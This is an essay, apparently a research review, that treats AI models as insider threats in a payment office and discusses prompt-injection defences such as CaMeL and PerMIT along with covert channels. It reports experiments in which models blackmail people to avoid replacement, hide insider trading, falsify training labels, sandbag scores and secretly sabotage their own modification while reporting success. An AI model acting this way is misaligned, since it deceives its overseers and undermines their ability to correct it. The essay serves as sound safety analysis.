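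Martin and Mercer discuss an experiment in which researchers had a model act as a stock trader, gave it an inside tip, and told it that management disapproved of insider trading. The model traded on the tip anyway and hid the real reason from its manager. Martin and Mercer think it could have done this without intending to deceive. It had instructions to make money, and it may not have concluded, as most employees would, that disobeying management is likely to get you fired.

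We don't need to know who is right to limit the damage. The trade is illegal and the report to the manager is false in either case, and a rule that kept the model from trading without approval would stop both. To that extent, the description "functionally indistinguishable" is fair.

The disagreement matters more when the company decides what to do next. If the model misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions should solve the problem. If its behaviour tends towards profit whatever the instructions say, clearer instructions might only lead to better concealment. Martin and Mercer themselves accept that harmful behaviour nobody designed or asked for might emerge. They seem to doubt the word "intend" more than the risk.

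Pistillo and colleagues go too far, though, when they conclude that models have become functionally indistinguishable from "human personnel". Many measures in insider programmes have no obvious equivalent for a model. Pistillo and colleagues mention one, engaging with individuals who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, but none of their three minimum recommendations corresponds to it.

### Punishment, careers and personal history

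Hanssen told his debriefers that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very high. The inspectors noticed that he stopped spying in December 1991, just as the FBI and CIA began a new hunt for moles, and they doubted his claim that he stopped out of guilt. An audit can therefore protect an organisation even when it finds nothing, because people who expect an audit behave better.

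It is much less clear what could deter a model. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary action, but their discussion of deterrence is about outsiders, who might stop trying to manipulate a model if they expected to fail and be exposed. A threat can only work on a model that adapts its behaviour in response. Such a model could also adapt to gaps in oversight, like the model that is careful only above the audit threshold, or like Hanssen, who found gaps and resumed spying in 1999.

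Most employees have a reason to stay honest because they could lose their salary, pension and reputation. A model has none of these to lose, but it also lacks some common human motives for betrayal. Hanssen returned to spying in 1999 partly because of credit-card debts and school fees, and a quarter of the spies in the report that the defence handout cites had been through a life crisis.

The same facts make people easier to investigate. Hanssen had a bank account, a wife who once caught him with a Soviet message in the basement, and a brother-in-law in the FBI who reported unexplained cash to a supervisor, though the supervisor dismissed the report. A model has no life outside work to investigate. Martin and Mercer suggest substitutes, such as examining the training data and reading the "model card", a document in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results. They compare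 the card to a CV, and it has the same weakness, since the applicant's side writes it. They also imagine an official body keeping a record of models' misconduct, which would be better evidence because that body would not be selling the models.

A model also can't be held accountable for what it does. Martin and Mercer note that people haven't agreed on who should be accountable when an autonomous vehicle crashes. A company can at least name a person who decides what each model may access and who is accountable for giving the payment model too much authority.

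### Many copies of one insider

The comparison with employees is weakest where a company runs many copies of the same model. If one clerk out of 20 turns out to be a thief, the other 19 are probably honest, but if one copy of a model has a misaligned goal, the other copies have it too.

Shared goals among copies of a model undermine separation of duties. A company could divide the work as Clark and Wilson recommended, with one copy preparing orders, another recording deliveries and a third approving payments, but copies with the same goal are accomplices from the start. Choosing copies at random does not help. If two of 20 clerks are corrupt, the chance of randomly picking both is 1 in 190, but if the company uses 20 copies of a bad model, every pair is bad.

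Using a variety of models, as Nadella demands, helps to the extent that the models fail differently, but their errors often overlap heavily. A company gets more from the principle by mixing kinds of worker. For example, the model can match invoices to orders while a person confirms that the goods arrived.

One advantage of a shared disposition is that what a company learns about a model applies to every other customer using the same version, whereas finding a dishonest clerk is little evidence about clerks elsewhere. Nadella's call for companies to disclose failures across the industry is therefore more useful for models than it would be for people.

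### Testing, resetting and denying memory

Testers can routinely put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times and erase its memory of the test after each attempt, which no employer can do with an applicant. Martin and Mercer suggest that testers with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, whereas a reliable judgement of a person takes much longer.

The payment company could test for selective failure directly by showing the model the same fraudulent invoice twice, once with a note saying that auditors will review the day's payments and once with a note saying that they won't. A person would recognize the test by the second invoice. If the model approves the fraud more often when told that nobody will check, the company has learned something that no background investigation could reveal about a clerk. If the model approves none of 10,000 such invoices, the company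 can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than about 3 in 10,000 under the same conditions. The model might still behave differently at work than it does in tests.

A company can also deny a model memory, without which Hanssen could not have spied as he did. He spent more than a year collecting documents for his last successful delivery, and he followed the FBI's hunt for a mole while it was going on. A model that starts every task with no record of earlier ones can do neither, unless it can leave notes for later sessions in a shared file or database, so the company has to control those too. Resetting removes only what the model has picked up since training, so a goal in the weights is still there at the start of the next task. Denying memory also makes a model less useful for jobs such as a clerk's, which require remembering suppliers from one day to the next.

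A model can change more suddenly and completely than an employee. Martin and Mercer point out that a supplier may alter part of a hosted system without telling its users, and that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the first deployment did. A company that takes the comparison with staff seriously should give permissions to a particular version of a model and treat the next version as a new applicant.

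### Withdrawing access

Cancelling a model's credentials takes seconds, and there is no laptop to recover. Martin and Mercer think a model is less likely than a former employee to keep causing harm after its access ends, since an employee leaves with years of knowledge. However, if the company trained the model further on its own data, some of that data may be recoverable from the weights. The model may also have written programs that are still running, or created accounts that still work.

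Martin and Mercer also thought it unlikely that a model would turn hostile because somebody planned to decommission it. In later experiments, some models blackmailed people who were about to replace them, so the period before revoking a model's access may need as much care as the period before revoking an employee's.

Knowing when to withdraw access is harder. The FBI had many chances to restrict Hanssen's access, and each time somebody accepted an excuse or let the matter drop. That is a good reason to define disqualifying behaviour in advance, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. But a rule that disqualified a model for any wrong approval would be useless. A model that errs at random in 0.01% of cases will make about 100 mistakes in a million payments, so the company would have to withdraw its access almost at once.

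A better rule would depend on where the mistakes fall. If 100 payments in each batch of a million are large, random errors at that rate would affect a large payment in only about one batch in 100, and two or more in about one batch in 20,000. So two wrong approvals of large payments in one batch are a good reason to suspend the model, even if its overall error rate hasn't risen. A bug could produce the same pattern, but the company doesn't need to know the cause before suspending the model, just as it doesn't need to know a clerk's motives before revoking the clerk's access.

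The company needs a way to carry on without the model. When it suspends one clerk, the other 19 can share the work, but when it suspends a model because of a suspected goal, it has to suspend every copy. If a clerk can properly check 100 payments a day, replacing a model that handles a million payments a year would take more than 40 clerks. A company that no longer employs those clerks will be tempted to accept the story about the colour printer. The company could keep a different model in reserve, or plan to have one person approve the 100 large payments while the small ones wait.

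## The view that a model can be trusted for some properties and not for others

A company that can't tell when to suspend a model can decide in advance which of its promises depend on the model. On this view, asking whether to trust a model has to include asking what to trust it for. Lampson wrote that a trusted system "must be trusted for something", and gave the example of a power supply. If the power fails, the system stops, so its owner has to trust the supply for availability (prompt service). But a power cut doesn't reveal a secret or pay a false invoice, so the owner doesn't have to trust the supply for secrecy or for integrity (data and money changing only as the rules allow).

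The trusted computing base can therefore be different for each policy. The payment company might promise to pay only for goods it ordered and received (integrity), to pay within 30 days (availability), and to keep suppliers' bank details to itself (secrecy). Where the company puts the model determines which of these promises depend on it.

### Three placements in the payment office

In the riskiest placement, the model approves payments and the bank carries them out. A bug could then cause an order priced in yen to be paid as the same number of dollars, and instructions hidden in white text or a misaligned goal could lead the model to approve false invoices. In either case, only the bank's own limits cap the loss.

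The company could instead let the model propose payments and have a fixed rule decide. The model reads the invoice and fills in an order number, an amount and a currency. A short program looks up the order and the delivery in records the model can't change. It pays if the proposal matches the records and the order hasn't already been paid, and it takes the bank account from the supplier file. If a bug makes the model misread the currency, the program rejects the payment. White text in the invoice can make the model propose anything, but the program refuses to pay money the company doesn't owe.

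The program refuses the same payments if the model has a misaligned goal, but the model can still choose among the payments it allows. It could process one supplier's invoices first and another's last. It could also exploit any slack in the rule. If the program accepts amounts up to 5% above the order to allow for shipping, the model could add 5% to every invoice. On the million payments from the earlier example, worth almost $11 million, that would cost about $550,000. A bug might also add the 5%, and a hijacker could add it to one supplier's invoices.

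In the third placement, the program prepares each payment from the records and the model may only refuse. Let R be the set of payments the program allows and H the set the model holds back. Then

payments made = R \ H

which means everything in R except what is also in H. Whatever the model does, the company never makes a payment that the program would not have made without it. A bug might hold some good payments. A supplier could hide text that tells the model to hold a competitor's invoices, if the model reads both suppliers' documents together. A model with a misaligned goal could hold all 100 of the large payments. If the company paid a late fee of 2% on them, that would cost $200,000, whereas a model that approved 100 false invoices of the same size would cost $10 million.

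So the direct harm from letting a model refuse payments is that some are lost or delayed. This can be serious, since a small supplier could go bankrupt waiting for its money. The reasoning also applies only to policies that forbid something. Lampson describes a traffic light whose safety rule is that two conflicting roads never both get a green light. A light stuck on red in every direction obeys the rule, but drivers lose patience and start to ignore it. Clerks who see a model hold up hundreds of good payments will probably find a way around it too.

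The model can also fail to refuse a bad payment. This leaves the company no worse off than without the model, unless the company dropped another check because it had the model. If a clerk used to look for forged delivery notes and the company gave that job to the model alone, the company now depends on the model to catch forgeries, even though the model can only refuse payments.

| Policy | Does it depend on a model that approves? | On a model that proposes? | On a model that may only refuse? |
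|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for goods the records show as ordered and received | Yes | No | No |
| Pay within 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep bank details secret | Yes, if it sees them | Yes, if it sees them | Yes, if it sees them |
| Catch forged delivery notes, if nobody else checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### CaMeL

The best-known agent design of the second kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the documents, and writes a short Python program that sets out every step in advance. A quarantined model reads the documents and answers questions about them, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came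 from, and can check every tool call against a security policy.

To process an invoice, the program might get the order number and amount from the quarantined model, compare them with the order, and pay if they match. Instructions hidden in white text on the invoice reach only the quarantined model. They may get it to report a false amount, but they can't add a step that emails the supplier list to a stranger. Policies guard against false data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a recipient's address. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, so a policy can block the transfer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which can't stop a plausible-looking email containing secrets if it lets the agent send email at all.

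Hostile text can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program pays when the amounts match and otherwise holds the invoice, a false amount can determine which it does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because both outcomes were in the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as "temporally local", which makes them a poor fit for rules about a whole series of actions.

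As with Secure-CUA, a planner with a misaligned goal could write a harmful step into the program. Only the policies could block that step, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying hijacking, since the planner never sees the attacker's text, but it means the user trusts the planner completely for integrity.

They also found that CaMeL's protection can disappear when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. One agent fetched the records from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third agent sent the message, with each agent running CaMeL. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The first two agents handled it safely as data. But the coordinating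 agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's instructions and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded.

### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to agents that keep a memory between sessions. This memory gives attackers more time, because a web page the agent reads in March can plant a note that does nothing until the agent pays a bill in June.

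PerMIT's protected model plans the work and calls the tools, but it can read only what the user has typed or approved. It receives everything else as a handle, a label that it can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Before the contents reach the tool, a gate shows the user the exact text and the name of the tool, and the user accepts or rejects it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design, and a computer proof checker has verified the core of both:

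- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed, or one that the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
- Take two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices, but different hidden memories. If the approval screens and the user's decisions are the same in both, the protected model does the same things in both.

The proofs treat the models as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign", so the theorems hold even if a model is hostile. The trusted base contains the interpreter, the display, the log, the list of sensitive tools, and the part that distinguishes typed text from pasted text, but no models.

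A hostile model can still do harm. If a user has typed the account numbers of two suppliers and two amounts, $50 and $50,000, the model can send $50,000 to the supplier who is owed $50, because the user typed both that account number and that amount. Jiang and colleagues call this a "utility failure" and put it outside their threat model. The first theorem also places no restriction on tools that take no values, such as a button that cancels all pending payments. The model can also delete approved memories without asking.

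PerMIT's users therefore don't have to trust the model about where a value came from, but they do have to trust it to use the value properly. Trust about a value's origin matters most when the threat is hijacking, and trust about its use matters most when the threat is a misaligned goal. A payment company could prevent some misuse with a rule that checks the supplier, amount and order together. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people could review combined content before approving it, but they haven't tested this.

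### Misleading the person who approves

PerMIT reduces every attack through memory to a single decision at the gate, so whoever makes that decision is in the trusted base, including another model if the user hands it the job. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, no attack got past a gate run by a model, while a gate that accepted everything let through 0% to 10% of attacks, depending on the agent's model. But model gatekeepers also rejected useful material. On a 100-point scale combining seven abilities, agents scored 86 to 96 with a gate that always decided correctly, and 50 to 80 with one of the small models as gatekeeper.

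A proposal can mislead the person who approves it. Jiang and colleagues describe a quarantined model that gives a malicious item a harmless-looking preview. The approval screen will still show the item's true text, but the preview may influence what the user looks at and types next, and PerMIT treats typed text as trusted. Jiang and colleagues also admit that users are least reliable when they approve a long batch at once, because the approval screen can display every item without the user reading it.

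In the payment office, the model might write: "This supplier has changed banks, as its letter of 3 May confirms. Please approve the new account." A hijacker could have forged the letter, or a model with a misaligned goal could have made it up. Lampson's purchasing system suggests a partial solution, in which a complicated database finds the order that matches a delivery and a simple trusted program shows a person that order next to the proposed payment. The clerk would see the bank account on file beside the new one, and would not have to rely on the model's description of the change. This helps only if the records contain what the clerk needs, and they don't show whether the supplier really has changed banks. To find that out, someone has to ring the supplier on a number that didn't come from the letter.

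### When the text is the product

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) treats the model as untrusted and allows for the possibility that its supplier trained it to be hostile. Each input gets a trust level based on the channel it arrived on, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request, a document or the web. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels. Lampson wrote in 1990 that nobody had applied this kind of integrity rule in practice. A monitor outside the model uses the levels to decide which task to carry out and whether each action may go ahead. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted inputs can't change either decision.

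The proof doesn't cover what the model writes, so Shkolnikov could only measure how well the answers resisted hidden instructions. Cleaning and labelling the inputs raised the share of attacks that failed from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when attackers adapted to the defence, but a hostile supplier could still steer the text.

This hardly matters for a payment, because the money moves only if the monitor allows it. But in much other work, people need the text itself. A manager might ask a model which of two suppliers to sign a ten-year contract with. Both contracts are permitted, so no rule will stop the manager from signing the wrong one. A defender of this view can sensibly reply that the company should admit that it trusts the model's judgement on this question, and get a second opinion if the contract is large. But the defender then concedes that splitting trust by property does little for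 open-ended work, where people care most about whether the advice is good.

### A model as go-between

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose relying on a model for this sort of judgement in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. The model would act as a trusted intermediary between parties who don't want to show each other their data. Shumailov also worked on CaMeL, so the two approaches don't come from opposing groups.

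In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data safely, but the business doesn't want to reveal its code. They agree on a model, a question and two permitted answers, "YES" and "NO". The model reads the code in a sealed environment and answers. Cryptographic methods can compute on private data without an intermediary, but only if the calculation is exactly defined, and a question like "does this code endanger customers?" isn't defined that exactly.

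The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- The model keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- Information enters and leaves only by agreed routes, and nobody can tamper with the mechanism that enforces this.
- The parties can verify that the agreed model, question and limits are the ones in use.
- The model is capable of the task.
- The model is aligned with what the parties expect of it, and vetting has found no known vulnerabilities or backdoors.

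The first three are mostly about the environment, and engineers can work on them without knowing anything about the model's goals. For example, Shumailov and colleagues imagine X-raying a chip to check it against its blueprints, then running it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The last two are about the model itself. Shumailov and colleagues test capability with a puzzle about a coloured graph, which is a network of linked points. The model has to say whether any two linked points have the same colour, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but a more capable model is not necessarily better aligned.

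The regulator's case splits trust in the opposite way from the payment program's case. A single "YES" or "NO" can reveal at most one bit, so the business hardly has to trust the model for secrecy. But the regulator relies entirely on the model for a correct answer. A bug could make the model miss a flaw. The business could hijack it by hiding the instruction "answer NO" in a comment in its own code. A model with a misaligned goal could answer "NO" whenever that served the goal. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography.

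Longer answers weaken secrecy as well. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the idea for tasks such as telling two parties which kinds of suspicious pattern their lists of flagged bank accounts share. They ran the model inside secure hardware, which keeps outsiders from reading its memory, and found that its answers could still reveal private inputs. They trained the model not to repeat sensitive details and added a monitor that rewords answers containing them. Leaks became negligible in their tests, and scores on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. However, secrecy now depends on the training and the monitor as well as the hardware.

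### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have known for half a century how hard it is to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it didn't leak any. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program can write to storage that another program reads later. It can hide information in a legitimate output, such as the amount on the bill it sends the customer. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something that nobody meant to carry information at all. In his 1990 paper, Lampson gives the example of a program that has information about a surprise attack and signals it by filling up the disk. Another program, which isn't authorized to have that information, detects the signal when it can't save a file.

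Even a model that is only allowed to refuse payments can send information this way, because each payment it holds or lets through can carry one bit. A 16-digit account number has 10^16 possible values, which is between 2^53 and 2^54, so 54 decisions are enough to transmit it. A supplier with 54 unpaid invoices could work out the number by seeing which ones the company paid on time.

The three causes of failure differ in whether anyone could decode the holds. A bug might make the holds depend on the account number by accident, but nobody would know how to read them. A hijacker can supply the code in the white text, for example by telling the model to hold this invoice if the seventh binary digit of the account number is a 1. A model with a misaligned goal would need a receiver that had the code, which might be another copy of the same model.

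Lampson thought designers would have to list every channel and block each one, and doubted that anyone could rigorously find them all in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. For instance, to stop programs from signalling through timing, which PerMIT's proofs do not cover, the system would have to show each program a clock that depended only on that program's activity.

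The simplest defence is to keep the secret away from the model. In the second and third placements, the paying program can fill in the bank account itself, so the model never needs to see it. This doesn't work for an intermediary, because it has to read both parties' secrets. The parties can only limit how much it outputs and how often they query it.

### What the limits cost

Agents under tighter limits usually finish fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks in which one agent hands work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

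Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of every tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

On a separate benchmark, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test with no protection, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

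Protection can reduce an agent's usefulness much more when a task changes along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after seeing something new, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Without protection, four models completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks. With CaMeL, none of the four completed any task, so it is unsurprising that no attack succeeded either. CaMeL had appeared to reduce usefulness much less on an earlier benchmark, AgentDojo, but Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks required a change of plan.

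The result is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which CaMeL is designed to do. All four models were also older ones, and the results of Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that stronger models tend to do better under the restrictions. Other designs give up some certainty for flexibility. DRIFT, for example, starts with a plan but allows changes that a checker approves. It completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with the three stronger models, and about 1% to 3% of attacks succeeded.

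A payment office can accept CaMeL's restrictions more easily than most users, because nearly every invoice goes through the same steps. A shopping assistant that handles login pages, discount codes and sold-out items can't write its whole plan in advance. Its owner could let it browse freely and fill the basket, and have a separate program ask for approval of the final price and delivery address.

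## Whether models act on goals of their own

A spending cap works whatever the model's goals are, but a company can rely on the model's judgement within the cap only if the model's failures don't cluster where they do the most damage. That depends partly on whether models act on unintended goals. Researchers have recorded models blackmailing, sabotaging, lying and cheating, mostly in tests. In each case the model might have made an error, misread its instructions, played a part that the situation suggested, or acted on a goal nobody intended.

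### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment". In one scenario, a model worked as an assistant at an invented company, with an objective to pursue and a mailbox to read. The emails revealed that the company planned to replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. In other scenarios, a model could leak secrets to a competitor. According to Willison, Anthropic tested 16 models, and models from every developer did such things in at least some cases when there was no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their objective.

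Error is a poor explanation, because a useful threat requires connecting the affair, the engineer and the planned replacement. Role-play is a much better one, and Anthropic's researchers now favour something close to it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether the habit had spread from another part of training, or whether the safety training had a gap. It settles mainly on the gap, since Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely in ordinary chats, without tools. Given access to a mailbox and a chance to blackmail someone, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually does.

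Two of their experiments support this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often when it was. In the other experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The role-play explanation predicts this drop, but the drop doesn't prove that fiction caused the blackmail, since good examples might help whatever the cause.

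A threat does the same harm to the engineer whether or not the model is playing a character, but the reason for the threat helps predict when the model will be dangerous again. A model that makes threats because it is continuing a story is most dangerous when its situation resembles a story, so it would be less dangerous when processing invoices for printer paper. A model with a lasting goal of avoiding replacement would be dangerous during that work too.

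### The sceptics

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of this research repeats the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes to talk. Summerfield's group works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests models. In the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many researchers took this as evidence that she was composing language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange.

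Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in AI. According to a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher operated the browser.

They also object that some studies lack comparisons. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted an unexpected move as a possible "hack", although the model might just have played badly. They do accept the study's claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. In other studies, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that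 another is better, and nobody would find that alarming.

Summerfield and colleagues especially criticize the blackmail study because its scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the objective and put the model under heavy pressure. They compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since an audience can learn little from the performance about what the actor does at home. Martin and Mercer had made a similar point about the model that traded on an inside tip, since it had been told to make money.

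Aengus Lynch, who co-wrote the blackmail study, replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team did close off the harmless options one by one, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote that the team had said prominently that the study was a stress test and not normal use.

Lynch's reply answers the charge that the researchers ordered the blackmail. It doesn't show how often a model would resort to blackmail without the pressure, which was Summerfield and colleagues' main point. I think the sceptics had the stronger argument on the 2025 evidence. But they never claimed that future models were unlikely to have goals of their own, and they asked for experiments with proper controls, some of which now exist.

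### What would separate a goal from an error

Suppose the payment model has approved several false invoices. The company could try three things.

- **Block the route.** The company starts to require a delivery number with every approval. A model that had merely overlooked missing deliveries would now notice them. If its behaviour tended towards clearing the queue, it might begin to invent delivery numbers. This tests whether the model reaches the same end by different means.
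- **Change the consequences.** The company leaves the invoices alone and changes only what happens after an approval. A model that confuses yen with dollars will do so whatever happens afterwards.
- **Correct the model.** The company explains the mistake, or retrains the model on correct decisions. A misunderstanding should disappear. A goal might survive, or turn up again in a different job.

A model following a bad instruction, such as "clear the queue at all costs", could pass all of these tests, because the instruction gives it a goal that is not its own. A model playing a dishonest clerk could also pass them by improvising in its role. Evaluators therefore also need to ask whether the goal came from the model's instructions, the story it was acting out or its training.

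*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has goals, and that such measurements only indicate how well some formal model of a goal-seeking agent fits the system. This matters less here if "goal" means a tendency in a model's outputs, because the company then only needs to know whether assuming a goal predicts the next false approval better than assuming a mistake does.

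### Changing only the consequences

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the cleanest experiment of this kind. Developers often use one model to grade another, and the grades can determine what future models learn. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an operator's instructions in 18 transcripts. In each one, Sonnet had refused an instruction to help either with experiments meant to distress AI models or with running a system for surveilling citizens, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

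Lynch and colleagues then varied one sentence about what the labels were for. In the standard version, transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used as examples of what not to do, so that future models would refuse less. In the reversed version, transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls with the standard sentence and 16.7% with the reversed sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls (67) with the standard sentence and 3.3% (3) with the reversed one. The transcripts, the question and the right answer were the same each time.

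Ordinary error can't account for a difference that large, though a misreading accounts for some of the wrong labels. When Lynch and colleagues left the sentence out, Mythos Preview was still wrong in 27.8% of calls, often because it counted an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher rule. They then specified that any refusal is non-compliant, whatever the reason, and Mythos Preview's error rate under the standard sentence dropped to 6.7%. But it now gave no valid label in about three-quarters of calls, mostly because it declined to give one, which Anthropic's principles allow, whereas Opus 4.8 mostly gave the right answer.

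Another version of the test gave the judges an explicit option to decline. They usually took it, but under the standard sentence Opus 4.8 still returned a false "compliant" in 16.7% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. With the sentence reversed, the rate was at most 3.3% for every Claude judge. Because the judges could have declined, it is hard to attribute the false labels to a badly worded form.

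Role-play seems less likely here than it did with the blackmail because a labelling task has little drama, though some judges did describe the set-up as an attack on their training. These models' outputs are best described as tending to protect a kind of refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to have some of the values behind those refusals, but it does not want Claude to influence training by falsifying labels, which its principles forbid. Something similar might happen in the payment office if a model trained to care about working conditions held back a supplier's invoices and gave a false reason.

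Four models from other companies mislabelled between 1% and 14% of the transcripts under the standard sentence. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and didn't look as hard for topics that might lead GPT or Gemini to mislabel transcripts.

### Pleasing the grader

Another experiment concerns a goal that training might produce. In reinforcement learning, the stage in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, the model could learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward instead of what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

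Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished. The documents never described how any AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

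Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
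| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So the documents that changed its behaviour were the ones saying the grader valued honesty, even though they also said OpenAI's leaders did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

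Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents. They used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Between the early and late versions, the grader's influence grew, but the balance among the other three hardly changed. The researchers also tried the method on models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one preference, the shift towards the grader's side rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one such model and from 2 to 15 in another.

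The result is limited to one training run, without the safety training that a released model gets, and to short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked for. The method partly failed one trial, because a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method.

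Even so, a goal explains the late version better than the alternatives do. In one published example, the model recalled that the leaders objected to broken promises, reasoned that a grader would check only whether the tests passed, and called its own plan deception, so it had not misread anything. The experiment can't show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show that the tendency extends beyond tasks that look like training, and Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as a property of a model in a particular kind of task.

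Such a goal would be a problem for the payment company, because a model that works for its grader behaves perfectly where it expects somebody to grade the right thing but may not elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite one of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

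### The same end by different means

Lynch and colleagues also placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove internal features from a model, including some linked to introspection. The model under test played a research assistant. The files showed that the assistant had objected twice, and that the project leader had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it put a file of zeros where the training program would load it, so the program ran normally but changed nothing. The model then reported success, and admitted the switch only when the leader asked pointed questions. In other runs it edited configuration files or rewrote the program, and in one variant it made up the results the team expected. Most of the other 11 models sometimes interfered openly,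 but only one hid an intervention, in a single run.

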